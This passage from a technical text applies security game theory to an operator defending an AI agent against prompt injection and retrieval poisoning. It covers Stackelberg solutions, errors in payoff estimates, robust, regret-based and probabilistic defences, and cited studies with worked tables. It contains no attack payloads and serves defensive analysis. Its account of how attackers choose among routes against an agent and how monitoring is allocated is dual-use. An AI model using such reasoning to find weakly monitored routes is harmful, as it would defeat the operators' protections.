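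The attacker's choice depends only on the difference between the two attacks' expected payoffs. If the operator has overestimated both costs by the same amount, the errors cancel out. If both costs fall by 5%, the attacker stays with prompt injection, because its cost falls from 5 by 0.25, while the other attack's cost falls from 2 by only 0.1.

The jump from 15.3 to 37.0 would disappear only if both attacks did the same expected damage at the tie, which would require the operator's loss from a successful poisoning to be about 124 instead of 300. Bulinski and colleagues show that such coincidences are rare when the leader's payoffs are drawn at random between −W and W. The probability that the best commitment is mixed and the jump is no larger than Δ is then at most proportional to Δ/W. Real payoffs are not random draws, but an operator has no particular reason to expect two attacks to do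 equal damage at the split where the attacker is indifferent.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* that an error in the operator's estimates of the attacker's payoffs has the same effect as a small mistake by the attacker. Suppose each estimate is off by at most e. If the operator rates the attacker's best option e too low and another option e too high, the attacker's choice can look up to 2e worse than the best option by the operator's estimates. A defence that plans for all such near-best choices, like the one Gan and colleagues study, avoids the jump when errors are small.

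### Why more testing may not help

Running more tests reduces the harm from these errors much less than it should if the operator always plays the exact solution of the estimated game. Suppose the operator knows all the costs and gains, and estimates the two success probabilities by trying each attack on n cases. The split it calculates will fall a little above or below the one at which the attacker is indifferent between the two attacks. The attacker chooses poisoning if the split is too high and prompt injection if it is too low. These two outcomes are about equally likely however large n is.

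| Cases per attack | Typical error in the split | Chance that the attacker chooses poisoning | Operator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.073 | About half | 29 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | About half | 26.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.0007 | About half | 26.2 |

With more cases, the calculated split gets closer to 0.617, but the average loss settles at 26.2 if we treat the error in the split as normally distributed. This is halfway between 37.0 and 15.3, the loss predicted by the solution.

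In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result for games in which the leader chooses an action, the follower sees it and responds, and the leader can learn the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, only from noisy samples. For any number of samples and any method of using them, there is a game with two actions per player in which the leader has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing an action at least 0.5 worse than the best one. The leader cannot tell from the samples which of two nearly equal responses the follower prefers, and the leader's payoff depends heavily on which one the follower chooses.

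Sampling can still work in some games. The theorem shows only that, for any given number of samples, there is a game in which that number is too few. If the follower's best response to every leader action is better than the next best by at least some fixed amount, enough samples will identify a nearly optimal action for the leader. The worked example does not meet this condition, because the operator can choose any split, including the one that leaves the attacker indifferent.

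### When several defenders protect the same targets

A single defender can at least break a tie by moving its protection slightly, but several defenders may disagree on which way to break it. For example, a company that runs an agent and the cloud provider that hosts it might each prefer the attacker to choose the route that mainly hurts the other.

*Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) studies games with several defenders. Earlier work had each defender assume that any tie would go against it, so two defenders could plan for attacks on different targets even though the attacker would strike only one. That assumption also applies only when the attacker's payoffs are exactly equal, so the slightest change in them breaks the tie and makes the defenders' expected payoffs jump. As a result, there may be no exact Nash equilibrium among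 the defenders.

Mutzari and colleagues call a solution robust if it remains a solution of every game whose inputs are within a stated distance of the estimated ones. They show that the standard solution can fail this test even with one defender, using an example with two targets and enough resources to protect both completely.

| | Defender's payoff, target protected | Defender's payoff, target unprotected | Attacker's payoff, target protected | Attacker's payoff, target unprotected |
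|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on target 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack on target 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The standard solution protects both targets fully. The attacker then gets 0 from either, the tie goes to target 1, and the defender gets 3. Suppose instead that the attacker values a failed attack on target 2 at slightly more than 0, perhaps for the publicity. It then attacks target 2, and the defender's payoff drops to 1. (The printed proof gives a different figure, but the payoffs in the example imply 1.) The defender could have had almost 3 by leaving target 1 very slightly exposed.

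To remove the jump, Mutzari and colleagues assume that the attacker's choice is a little random, so the probability of attacking each target changes smoothly with the payoffs. The attacker rarely chooses a target that is clearly worse than its best option, but it attacks nearly equal targets with nearly equal probability. A small change in the inputs then changes each defender's expected payoff by at most a constant times the size of the change. As a result, an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game is also an approximate equilibrium of every game with similar inputs. They give an efficient method for finding such an equilibrium, as long as the attacker is not too random and the defenders do not have enough resources to make capture almost certain.

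A similar result holds for defenders who can form coalitions. An approximately stable arrangement always exists if the defenders left outside a breakaway group can coordinate their response to it. If they can't, there may be no stable arrangement.

The protection from smoothing depends on how random the attacker's choices actually are. Quantal response, one smooth rule, sets the odds of poisoning against prompt injection at e^(λd), where d is the attacker's payoff from poisoning minus its payoff from prompt injection, and λ is how sharply the attacker responds to that difference. In the worked example at x = 0.617, this rule gives the following losses.

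| λ | Loss if poisoning costs 2 | Loss if poisoning costs 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 26.2 | 31.2 |
| 100 | 26.2 | 37.0 |

When λ is 100, the change is technically smooth but abrupt in practice. The guarantees can also be loose. In a version of the two-target example with a single resource and payoffs from 0 to 3, Mutzari and colleagues allow for input errors of up to 0.01 and can guarantee only that the defender would gain no more than 0.665 by changing its strategy.

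### How mixed equilibria respond to errors

Some games have no jump at the solution, but a small error still shifts the recommended defence a long way. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* provides an example. In this poisoning game, the defender either switches its protection on or leaves it off, the attacker either attacks or does not, and neither sees the other's choice. Write r₀ for the success probability without protection, r₁ for the success probability with it, c for the attack cost and k for the cost of protection. The payoffs, with the defender's first, are

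| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protection on | −r₁ − k, r₁ − c | −k, 0 |
| Protection off | −r₀, r₀ − c | 0, 0 |

Suppose the attacker gains from attacking only when protection is off. If the defender always kept protection on, the attacker would never attack and the protection would be a waste of money. If the defender never turned it on, the attacker would always attack. The equilibrium is therefore mixed, and the defender must use protection with a frequency that leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking, while the attacker must attack with a frequency that leaves the defender indifferent between having protection on and off.

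If the defender has protection on with probability q, the attacker is indifferent when

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀ − c = 0, so q = (r₀ − c) / (r₀ − r₁)

If the attacker attacks with probability a, the defender is indifferent when

a × r₁ + k = a × r₀, so a = k / (r₀ − r₁)

How often the defender uses protection in equilibrium depends on the attacker's cost, not the defender's. This follows from the indifference conditions. Suppose the cost of protection fell and the defender used it more often. Attacking would no longer be worthwhile, so the attacker would stop, and the defender would then have no reason to use protection. In equilibrium, a lower cost of protection therefore reduces the frequency of attacks and leaves the frequency of protection unchanged.

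With r₀ = 0.6 and r₁ = 0.2, an attack cost of 0.3 gives a protection frequency of 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%. An attack cost of 0.4 gives 50%. An error of 0.1 in a number the defender can only infer therefore moves the recommendation by 25 percentage points. The errors do not all have the same effect:

| Input, if 0.01 higher | Change in protection frequency, starting from 75% |
|---|---|
| Attack cost, c | Down 2.5 points |
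| Success probability with protection, r₁ | Up about 1.9 points |
| Success probability without protection, r₀ | Up about 0.6 points |

An error in the success rate measured with protection on changes the frequency about three times as much as an equal error in the rate measured with it off. The frequency is also more sensitive to errors when protection is weak, because its formula divides by r₀ − r₁. If protection lowered the success probability from 0.6 to 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the attack cost would change the frequency by 10 percentage points.

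#### What the wrong frequency costs

Suppose protection costs k = 0.1, so the attacker attacks 25% of the time in equilibrium. If the true attack cost is 0.3 but the defender believes it is 0.4, the defender turns protection on only half the time. The attacker then gains 0.1 on average from each attack. An attacker that learns this will attack every time, and the defender's expected loss, including the cost of protection, rises from 0.15 to 0.45. If the true attack cost is 0.4 but the defender believes it is 0.3, the defender turns protection on 75% of the time when 50% would be enough. The attacker doesn't attack, and the defender loses only the 0.075 it spends on protection.

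The harm is again one-sided, but here it depends on the attacker learning what the defender does. If the attacker kept attacking 25% of the time, the defender would be indifferent between its options, and its loss would stay at 0.15 whichever it chose.

Even with a correct estimate, a higher attack cost can make successful attacks more likely. When the cost rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the attacker still attacks 25% of the time but meets protection less often, so the probability of a successful attack rises from 7.5% to 10%. The defender's total loss stays at 0.15 because its savings on protection exactly offset its losses from the additional successful attacks. Counting only successful attacks would therefore wrongly suggest that raising the attack cost had hurt the defender.

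#### When the mixture disappears

The mixed equilibrium exists only if r₁ < c < r₀ and k is less than r₀ − r₁. If protection costs more than the damage it prevents, the defender leaves it off. Similar thresholds decide whether an investment in a defence is worthwhile. If the attack cost leaves its range, the outcome changes abruptly:

| Attack cost | Protection on | Attack frequency | Defender's expected loss |
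|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 0.21 | 97.5% | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 75% | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.59 | 2.5% | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.61 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Between the two thresholds, the defender's loss does not depend on the attack cost. If the cost falls below 0.2, the loss doubles, because attacking is worthwhile even when protection is on. If the cost rises above 0.6, the loss drops to zero, because attacking is never worthwhile. An estimate of 0.3 ± 0.05 is therefore precise enough to predict the loss, but not how often the defender should use protection. An estimate of 0.2 ± 0.05 is not precise enough to predict either.

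### What stays stable

Two standard results bound the damage that errors can do when every payoff in the estimated game is within e of its true value.

In a zero-sum game, the value is the highest payoff that one player, the maximiser, can guarantee whatever the other does. If every estimated payoff is within e of the true payoff, the estimated value v̂ is within e of the true value v.

1. The maximiser's best strategy in the estimated game guarantees it at least v̂ on the estimated payoffs.
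2. No true payoff is more than e below its estimate, so the same strategy guarantees at least v̂ − e on the true payoffs. The true value v is therefore at least v̂ − e.
3. The same argument for the other player shows that v is at most v̂ + e.

The estimated strategy therefore guarantees at least v − 2e, though the best strategy may change completely. For example, if a defender expects to lose 10.0 with defence A and 10.1 with defence B, small errors can make B look better, but choosing B adds only 0.1 to the expected loss.

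The second result covers Nash equilibria and doesn't need a zero-sum game. Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, show that a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2e-equilibrium of the true game, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2e by changing its strategy alone. For any switch a player might make,

true payoff from switching ≤ estimated payoff from switching + e

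≤ estimated payoff from staying + e

≤ true payoff from staying + 2e

The middle step holds because staying is a best response in the estimated game. The other two use the limit on the errors.

#### Why neither result helps a Stackelberg defender

The first result applies only to zero-sum games. The second applies to the worked example, but it limits what each player can gain by changing its own strategy, not what a player can lose when its opponent changes strategy.

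In the operator's Nash equilibrium, x is 0.617, the attacker chooses prompt injection 60% of the time and poisoning 40%, and the operator expects to lose 24.0. If, as before, poisoning really costs the attacker 1.9, then e is 0.1 and the attacker can gain 0.06 ($60) by always choosing poisoning. That gain is well within the limit of 0.2, but the switch raises the operator's loss by $13,000, from 24.0 to 37.0. In the Stackelberg solution, the attacker gains $100 by switching and the operator loses another $21,700.

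This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because the operator's additional loss would equal the attacker's gain. In such a game, two responses that are worth nearly the same to the follower are also worth nearly the same to the leader. Bai and colleagues give this as the reason why sampling results for zero-sum games do not carry over to general-sum games. Bulinski and colleagues also note that every strong Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable. If the operator's loss in the worked example equalled the attacker's payoff, the error in the poisoning cost would raise that loss from 10.33 to 10.43.

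### Tighter bounds for sampled payoffs

The limit of 2e is often much larger than the actual effect of the errors, because e is the largest error anywhere in the game, even in a combination of strategies that nobody plays. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) derives tighter limits for games whose payoffs come from a simulator. Each entry in the payoff table pairs one defender strategy with one attacker strategy and takes many simulator runs to estimate. The paper's method simulates some entries and trains a model to predict the rest. It mostly simulates entries that probably affect the equilibrium and have uncertain predictions, and adds a few at random in case the uncertainty estimates miss some of the model's errors.

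The tighter limits weight each error by how often the opponent plays the strategy concerned. Let Δᵢⱼ be the estimated minus the true payoff to the defender when it plays i and the attacker plays j, and let pᵢ and qⱼ be the equilibrium probabilities of those strategies. The most the defender could gain by changing its strategy is then at most

maxᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ(−Δᵢⱼ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼΔᵢⱼ

The first term is large if the estimates understate the payoff of an alternative strategy, and the second is large if they overstate the payoff of the strategy the defender is playing. Other errors do no harm. Suppose the operator misjudges its own loss from a third attack by 50 and makes no other errors. If the attacker never uses that attack, the standard limit is still 100, but the weighted limit is zero. If the attacker uses it 2% of the time, the weighted limit is at most 2. Errors in the attacker's payoff from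 an unused attack still matter, however, because that attack might really be the attacker's best option.

#### How much tighter the bounds were

Lanier and colleagues tested the limits on three artificial games with 21 strategies per player, or 441 entries per game. They simulated 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% of the entries and ran each setting 16 times on each game, for 240 runs. They compared each limit with the true exploitability, the most that either player could gain by changing strategy while the other's stayed fixed. Every limit held in every run, after an allowance for the solver's error. Limits from the formula above averaged a quarter of the standard ones. The formula overestimated exploitability by a median factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the standard limit.

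In a separate experiment, each player's list of strategies grew over 12 rounds, and each method could simulate only 5% of the entries per round. The table shows final exploitability as a share of the payoff range. In the first game, each strategy has a hidden quality that determines its payoffs. In the second, Colonel Blotto, players divide soldiers between battlefields.

| | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
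|---|---|---|
| Lanier and colleagues' method | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Best other method with the same budget | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Simulating every entry, at about three times the cost | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The method clearly beat the others with the same budget. Its advantage over full simulation in the first game could be chance (p = 0.057), and in Blotto full simulation did better. The difference between the games has a simple explanation. If the players have n and m strategies and use s and t of them in equilibrium, only

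n × t + m × s − s × t

entries can affect what either player could gain by changing. In the first game each player uses two strategies, so 80 of the 441 entries matter. In Blotto each uses 12, and 360 matter.

Lanier and colleagues also built a game about a network of language-model agents that an attacker can subvert through prompt injection. Starting with 36 of 49 entries known, their method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more entry. A version that chose entries at random needed four. The test was small, but it suggests that an operator with an expensive simulator may not have to test every defence against every attack.

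Low exploitability does not guarantee that errors in the estimates will cause the defender little additional loss. Lanier and colleagues write that no attacker strategy can exploit the defender's equilibrium strategy by more than this amount, but this limits only the attacker's gain unless the game is zero-sum, and their games are not. In the worked example, the equilibrium has an exploitability of only 0.06 when poisoning costs 1.9, yet the operator can lose another 13.

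The tighter bounds also include the difference between the estimated and true payoffs, so nobody can calculate them without knowing the true payoffs. Lanier and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, but in their conclusion they describe the bounds as needing no access to the true payoffs. That description fits a separate guarantee in the paper, which an operator can calculate from simulated data alone. This guarantee assumes that switching to any entry the operator did not simulate would give a player the highest possible payoff, and it adds an allowance for noise in the simulated entries.

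That allowance is large when there are few runs per entry. For a game with 30 strategies per player and noise of 10% of the payoff range, four runs per entry give an allowance of about half the range. Reducing it to 5% of the range takes about 512 runs per entry. The experiments used four, so Lanier and colleagues could measure the exploitability of 0.024 in the first game only because they knew the true payoffs.

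## Solving the game when only ranges or distributions are known

The standard solution of the worked example, x = 0.617, leaves the attacker indifferent between prompt injection and poisoning, so a $100 error in an attack cost can raise the operator's loss from 15.3 to 37.0. An operator who knows each cost only roughly can do better with a robust solution, which is a defence chosen to perform acceptably for every input in a stated range. Alternatively, it can put probabilities on the inputs and minimise its average loss, but this requires knowing more about the attacker.

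### A range for each attack cost

Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, replace each of the attacker's payoffs with a lowest and a highest possible value, and make no assumption about which values in between are likelier. They judge a defence in three steps:

1. Calculate the lowest and highest payoff the attacker could get from each target.
2. Find the target whose lowest payoff is highest. The attacker can always get at least that much, so it will never choose a target whose highest payoff is smaller.
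3. Of the targets that remain, take the one where an attack hurts the defender most.

The best defence is the one with the smallest loss in step 3.

Suppose the operator thinks each attack cost may be off by up to 1 ($1,000). Prompt injection then costs the attacker between 4 and 6, and poisoning between 1 and 3.

| Share x | Attacker's payoff, prompt injection | Attacker's payoff, poisoning | Might the attacker choose poisoning? | Operator's worst expected loss |
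|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 12.0 to 14.0 | 8.0 to 10.0 | No | 18.0 |
| 0.583 | 10.7 to 12.7 | 8.7 to 10.7 | Only in a tie | 16.7 |
| 0.6 | 10.0 to 12.0 | 9.0 to 11.0 | Yes | 36.0 |
| 0.617 | 9.3 to 11.3 | 9.3 to 11.3 | Yes | 37.0 |

At x = 0.583 the two ranges only just touch, so the attacker stays with prompt injection whatever the costs turn out to be, and a slightly smaller x removes the last possible tie. The operator loses 16.7 instead of 15.3, about $1,300 more per attack, but an error of up to $1,000 in either cost can no longer raise its loss to 37.0.

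Games with thousands of targets have too many possible defences to compare one by one. Kiekintveld and colleagues instead guess a payoff for the defender, calculate the least protection that would guarantee it, then raise the guess if the defender has that much protection and lower it if not. Their program solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for 300. In 200 random games, the robust defence did only slightly worse than the standard one when the estimates were right.

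The method treats the defender's own payoffs as certain. This suits errors in attack costs, which affect only the attacker's payoff. An error in a success probability also changes the defender's loss, so the defender has to allow for the worst case in that loss too.

### How wide to make the range

Ranges also have to be estimated, and Kiekintveld and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to set their width. In experiments where they knew the full distribution of each payoff, they tried ranges extending from 0.6 to 2 standard deviations either side of the mean and kept whichever worked best. The best width changed with the number of targets and the amount of uncertainty. An operator facing a real attacker has to choose a width before seeing how well it works.

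Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, measured what happens when the range is wrong. In their game, an intruder tries to cross a network guarded by two patrols and reach one of three end points, worth 5, 10 and 3 to the intruder. The defender gets 1 for catching the intruder. They calculated a defence for each of several range widths, where a width of 2 covers errors of up to 1 in either direction. They then changed the intruder's values for the end points and recorded the defender's worst result.

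| Width of range | Predicted payoff | Worst payoff, errors up to 1 | Worst payoff, errors up to 2 | Worst payoff, errors up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard solution) | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The defence for width 2 achieved its guaranteed result for errors up to 1, but did worse than the standard solution for larger errors. A range that is too narrow can therefore be worse than no range. Doubling the width to 4 left the defender only 0.02 worse off and protected it against every error in the test. Even an unrealistic width of 40 beat the standard solution once the estimates were wrong. This is one small game, but it suggests widening the range whenever doing so leaves the defender only slightly worse off.

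In the worked example, the cost of widening the range rises steadily. The table assumes that no attack cost can fall below zero.

| Each attack cost may be off by | Robust share x | Operator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.617 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0 |
| 11 or more | 0.4 | 24.0 |

The operator never needs to go beyond the last row. At x = 0.4, both attacks cause an expected loss of 24, because 40 × 0.6 and 60 × 0.4 are equal. The operator can choose this split without knowing the attacker's costs or gains, and its expected loss will be at most 24 whatever the attacker does.

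The operator still needs the success probabilities. If it uses the upper ends of the intervals from its corrected tests, 0.56 for prompt injection and 0.30 for poisoning, the two losses are 56(1 − x) and 90x. They are equal at x = 0.384, where the operator loses at most 34.5. This operator loses more from poor knowledge of its own system than from knowing nothing about the attacker's costs.

### The smallest largest regret

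A common objection to planning for the worst case is that it can waste protection on a target where protection hardly helps. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with three targets and one unit of protection. The defender knows only that the attacker gets between 0 and 10 from an unprotected target and between −4 and 0 from a protected one.

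| | Defender's payoff, protected | Defender's payoff, unprotected | Worst-case defence | Minimax-regret defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −6 | −7 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Target 2 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Target 3 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0.22 |

The worst-case defence puts all the protection on target 1, since an attack there can do the most damage, though protection improves the result by only 1. If the attacker strikes target 2, the defender gets −6 when it could have had 5, a regret of 11. Minimax regret means choosing the defence whose largest regret over the range is smallest. Here that defence spreads the protection across all three targets, and its largest regret is 6.2.

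In the worked example, where each cost estimate may be off by up to 1, the two criteria agree on x = 0.583. The operator's regret there is largest if prompt injection really costs 4 and poisoning costs 3. Setting x = 0.65 would then have reduced its loss from 16.7 to 14.0, so its regret is 2.7. A lower x would increase that regret, and any higher x could lead the attacker to switch to poisoning, with a regret of more than 18.

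| Defence | Loss if the estimates are right | Worst loss, costs off by up to 1 | Largest regret, costs off by up to 1 | Worst loss, any costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, x = 0.617 | 15.3 | 37.0 | 21.7 | 37.0 |
| Robust to errors of 1, x = 0.583 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 2.7 | 35.0 |
| No knowledge of costs, x = 0.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 10.0 | 24.0 |

An operator who moves from the first row to the second gives up 1.3 and is safe from moderate errors. Moving on to the third row means giving up another 7.3 and adds protection only against errors larger than 1. This second move is a poor choice if the operator trusts its range, but a reasonable one if it made the range up.

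The worst-case and minimax-regret criteria lead to different defences when the range is wide. If each cost may be off by 8, the worst-case choice is x = 0.45, where the operator loses at most 22.0 and has a regret of at most 15.3. The minimax-regret choice is x = 0.524, which reduces the largest regret to 12.4 but raises the worst loss to 31.4 because the attacker might switch to poisoning. The worst-case defence is the better choice for an operator that could not absorb a loss of 31.4.

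Minimax regret is harder to compute, because the operator must compare its defence with the best alternative for each of infinitely many possible inputs. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues propose an algorithm, MIRAGE, that starts with a small sample of inputs and finds the defence with the smallest regret on that sample. It then searches for the inputs where this defence has the most regret, adds them to the sample and repeats. The search is approximate, but in their tests it came within 1% of slower methods. Games with 50 targets took about ten minutes, far longer than the interval method took.

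The operator can also use regret to decide what to investigate. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues have an expert answer questions such as "is the attacker's payoff here above the middle of the range?", and choose the question expected to reduce the largest regret most. In games with 20 targets, one of their shortcuts for choosing questions reduced regret significantly faster than picking targets at random. In the worked example, with errors of up to 1, the largest regret is two thirds of the combined width of the two cost ranges. Halving either range therefore lowers the largest regret from 2.7 to 2.0, so the operator should start with whichever cost is easier to research.

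### Allowing any nearly best response

Gan and colleagues replace the separate ranges with a single number, δ. In their robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker may choose any option whose payoff to it is less than δ below that of its best option, and the defender prepares for whichever of these would hurt the defender most. The method treats an operator's misjudgment of a cost and an attacker's mistake the same way.

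With δ = 2, the operator needs prompt injection to pay the attacker at least 2 more than poisoning:

40(1 − x) − 5 ≥ 20x − 2 + 2, so x ≤ 35/60 = 0.583

This is the interval solution again, since two errors of 1 in opposite directions can shift the comparison by 2.

Gan and colleagues also bound how much payoff the defender gives up by using the robust defence. The bound depends on how strongly the defender can steer the attacker. With all the monitoring on poisoning, the attacker's payoff from prompt injection is 37 higher than from poisoning. With all of it on prompt injection, the payoff from poisoning is 23 higher. The smaller of these differences, 23, is the inducibility gap, Δ. (Staying away can be left out because it never comes within 2 of the attacker's best option here.) If δ is less than Δ, the robust defence lowers the defender's payoff by at most a fraction δ/Δ of its payoff range.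 The operator's losses run from 0 to 60, so the bound is 60 × 2/23, or 5.2. The actual reduction is 1.3.

The proof is constructive. It starts with the standard solution, where the attacker's preferred route may have no lead, and mixes in a small weight on a defence that gives that route a large lead. In the worked example, a weight of 2/37 on x = 0 and 35/37 on x = 0.617 gives an average x of 0.583 and a lead of exactly 2.

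The calculation is easy for two or three attack routes but may be infeasible for many. Gan and colleagues' exact method has to consider every set of options that might be nearly best, and each extra option doubles the number of sets. They prove that even finding a close approximation is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every large game.

Stepping back from the tie also makes testing worthwhile again. If the operator sets x below the calculated split by three times the typical error, its average loss is about 24 with 50 test cases per attack and 16.2 with 5,000, because more data lets it step back less. If it instead played the exact solution of the estimated game, it would lose 29 and 26.5, respectively. Gan and colleagues prove more generally that, in games where small changes in δ have small effects, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the robust payoff grows in proportion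 to 1/ε².

All of this assumes one attacker. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) considers several followers who also respond to each other, so a single defence may lead to more than one equilibrium among them. The usual convention is to assume they reach the equilibrium that suits the leader. The paper argues that this equilibrium may be poor for the followers, who then have no reason to settle on it, so its method assumes the equilibrium that is worst for the leader.

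### Attackers who choose partly at random

A defence built against the most damaging of the attacker's near-optimal responses treats likely and unlikely mistakes by the attacker alike. Quantal response, the smooth rule from the games with several defenders, weights each mistake by its probability. Given λ, which measures how sharply the attacker responds to differences in payoff, the operator can calculate the probability of each attack under every split and choose the split with the lowest expected loss. The table leaves out the option not to attack.

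| λ | Best share x | Operator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.477 | 23.2 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 15.8 |

The more precise the attacker, the closer the operator can go to the tie at 0.617. But the operator also has to estimate λ, the attacker's precision, and overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. If the operator plans for λ = 10 and the true value is 1, it loses 23.2 when it could have lost 18.1. If it plans for 1 and the true value is 10, it loses 17.5 instead of 15.8, so an operator in doubt should assume a less precise attacker.

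With enough records of past attacks, researchers can fit the model to data. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes a version called SUQR, which replaces the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of a target's protection, reward and penalty, using the weights that best explain people's choices. SUQR predicted choices better than expected payoff did. However, when researchers fitted it to later experiments, the weights implied that attackers preferred heavily protected targets, although participants had chosen targets with moderate or light protection. The researchers fixed this by allowing for people misjudging probabilities. Such faults are hard to notice without plenty of data, and a company with a new AI agent may have almost no records of attacks, unlike wildlife rangers, who have records of frequent poaching.

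An attacker can also corrupt the data on purpose, a risk that Nguyen and Yadav (2022) address in *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response*. Suppose the attacker in the worked example chooses erratically for a while, so that the operator estimates λ as 0.1 rather than 10 and moves x from 0.607 to 0.477. If the attacker then returns to prompt injection, it earns 15.9 per attack instead of 10.7.

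A method called MATCH needs no model of how the attacker makes mistakes. The defender requires that whenever the attacker gives up some amount by choosing badly, the defender loses at most β times that amount. At a split x, an attacker who chooses poisoning gives up 37 − 60x, and the operator loses an extra 100x − 40, so the operator needs

100x − 40 ≤ β(37 − 60x), or x ≤ (40 + 37β) / (100 + 60β)

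Setting β = 0 gives x = 0.4, the split that requires no knowledge of the attacker. β = 1 gives x = 0.481 and a loss of 20.8, β = 10 gives x = 0.586 and a loss of 16.6, and x approaches 0.617 as β grows further. Experiments can't determine the right β, because it expresses how much the operator is willing to risk. MATCH had outperformed the leading method based on a model of human attackers, as Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) note in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, and SUQR was a response to that result.

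Two 2015 papers combine both lines of work to protect wildlife: *Making the most of our regrets* (Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues) and *Handling Payoff Uncertainty with Adversary Bounded Rationality in Green Security Domains* (Yadav, Nguyen and colleagues). Their algorithm, ARROW, minimises the largest regret when the payoffs are uncertain and the attacker is a fallible human.

### Probabilities for types of attacker

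In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender lists several types of attacker, each with its own gains and costs, and assigns each a probability. Each type plays its best response. The defender minimises its average loss across the types, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose most attackers of the operator's agent have the estimated costs of 5 and 2, but a fraction π are insiders who can plant documents in the store for nothing. An insider switches to poisoning once x exceeds 0.583. The operator has two sensible choices:

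- At x = 0.583, everybody uses prompt injection, and the operator loses 16.7.
- At x = 0.617, insiders use poisoning and the others use prompt injection. The operator loses 15.3 + 21.7π on average.

The two are equal when π is 0.062. If insiders make up 5% of attackers, the operator should ignore them and choose 0.617. If they make up 10%, it should choose 0.583.

Few operators could tell whether 5% or 10% of attackers are insiders. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues argue that assessing such probabilities can be nearly as hard as assessing the payoffs, particularly in counter-terrorism. One reply is that the operator only needs to judge whether insiders are more or less common than one attacker in 16. If it cannot tell, the cautious choice loses only 1.3 more than the alternative even when there are no insiders.

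A more serious problem is that adding types does not remove the jump. A Bayesian defence protects the operator only against the types on its list, and the ordinary attacker is still indifferent at x = 0.617, so a $100 error in that type's costs matters as much as before.

Computation is another obstacle. Ten attacker types that each choose among ten targets have 10¹⁰ possible combinations of responses, and a straightforward method must solve a linear program for each. Kiekintveld and colleagues note that these games are NP-hard, and that no exact method exists when the payoffs follow continuous distributions. They used their interval method as an approximation, replacing each distribution with a range around its mean. On 300 random games of each of three kinds, the approximation did best when the payoffs were spread evenly over a range, and slightly worse than the best existing method when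 they followed bell curves. Treating the mean payoffs as certain did badly every time.

### Predicting the attacker by simulation

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis in 2009 as a way for a defender to form probabilities about the attacker's choice without assuming that the attacker shares them. For each defence it is considering, the defender

1. puts a probability distribution on each number the attacker would use, such as its gains, its costs and its own view of the chance of success;
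2. draws a value from every distribution and works out what an attacker with those values would do;
3. repeats this thousands of times and records how often each attack comes out best; and
4. calculates its expected loss using those frequencies as probabilities.

The defender then picks the defence with the lowest expected loss. Because the distributions are continuous, the attacker's predicted behaviour changes gradually with x, so minimising expected loss also determines how far from the tie to set x.

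Suppose the operator thinks every error between −1 and 1 in each attack cost is equally likely. The best split is then x = 0.586, with an expected loss of 16.6. The attacker switches to poisoning in about one in 400 cases, a risk the operator accepts in return for slightly better protection against prompt injection. Knowing the distribution saves about $50 per attack compared with the interval solution. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, large errors are possible, and the best split drops to 0.569, with an expected loss of 17.6.

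Choosing between those two distributions makes more difference than having a distribution at all. Supporters of the method can fairly argue that any defence implies some view of the attacker, and that writing this view down lets colleagues challenge it. But writing it down does not add data, and an operator with no basis for a distribution loses little by using a range.

The analysis is also harder if the attacker cannot see the defence. The attacker must then predict what the defender will do, the defender must predict that prediction, and so on. Analysts usually stop after a step or two, and choosing where to stop is another judgement.

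### Classifiers for an unknown attacker

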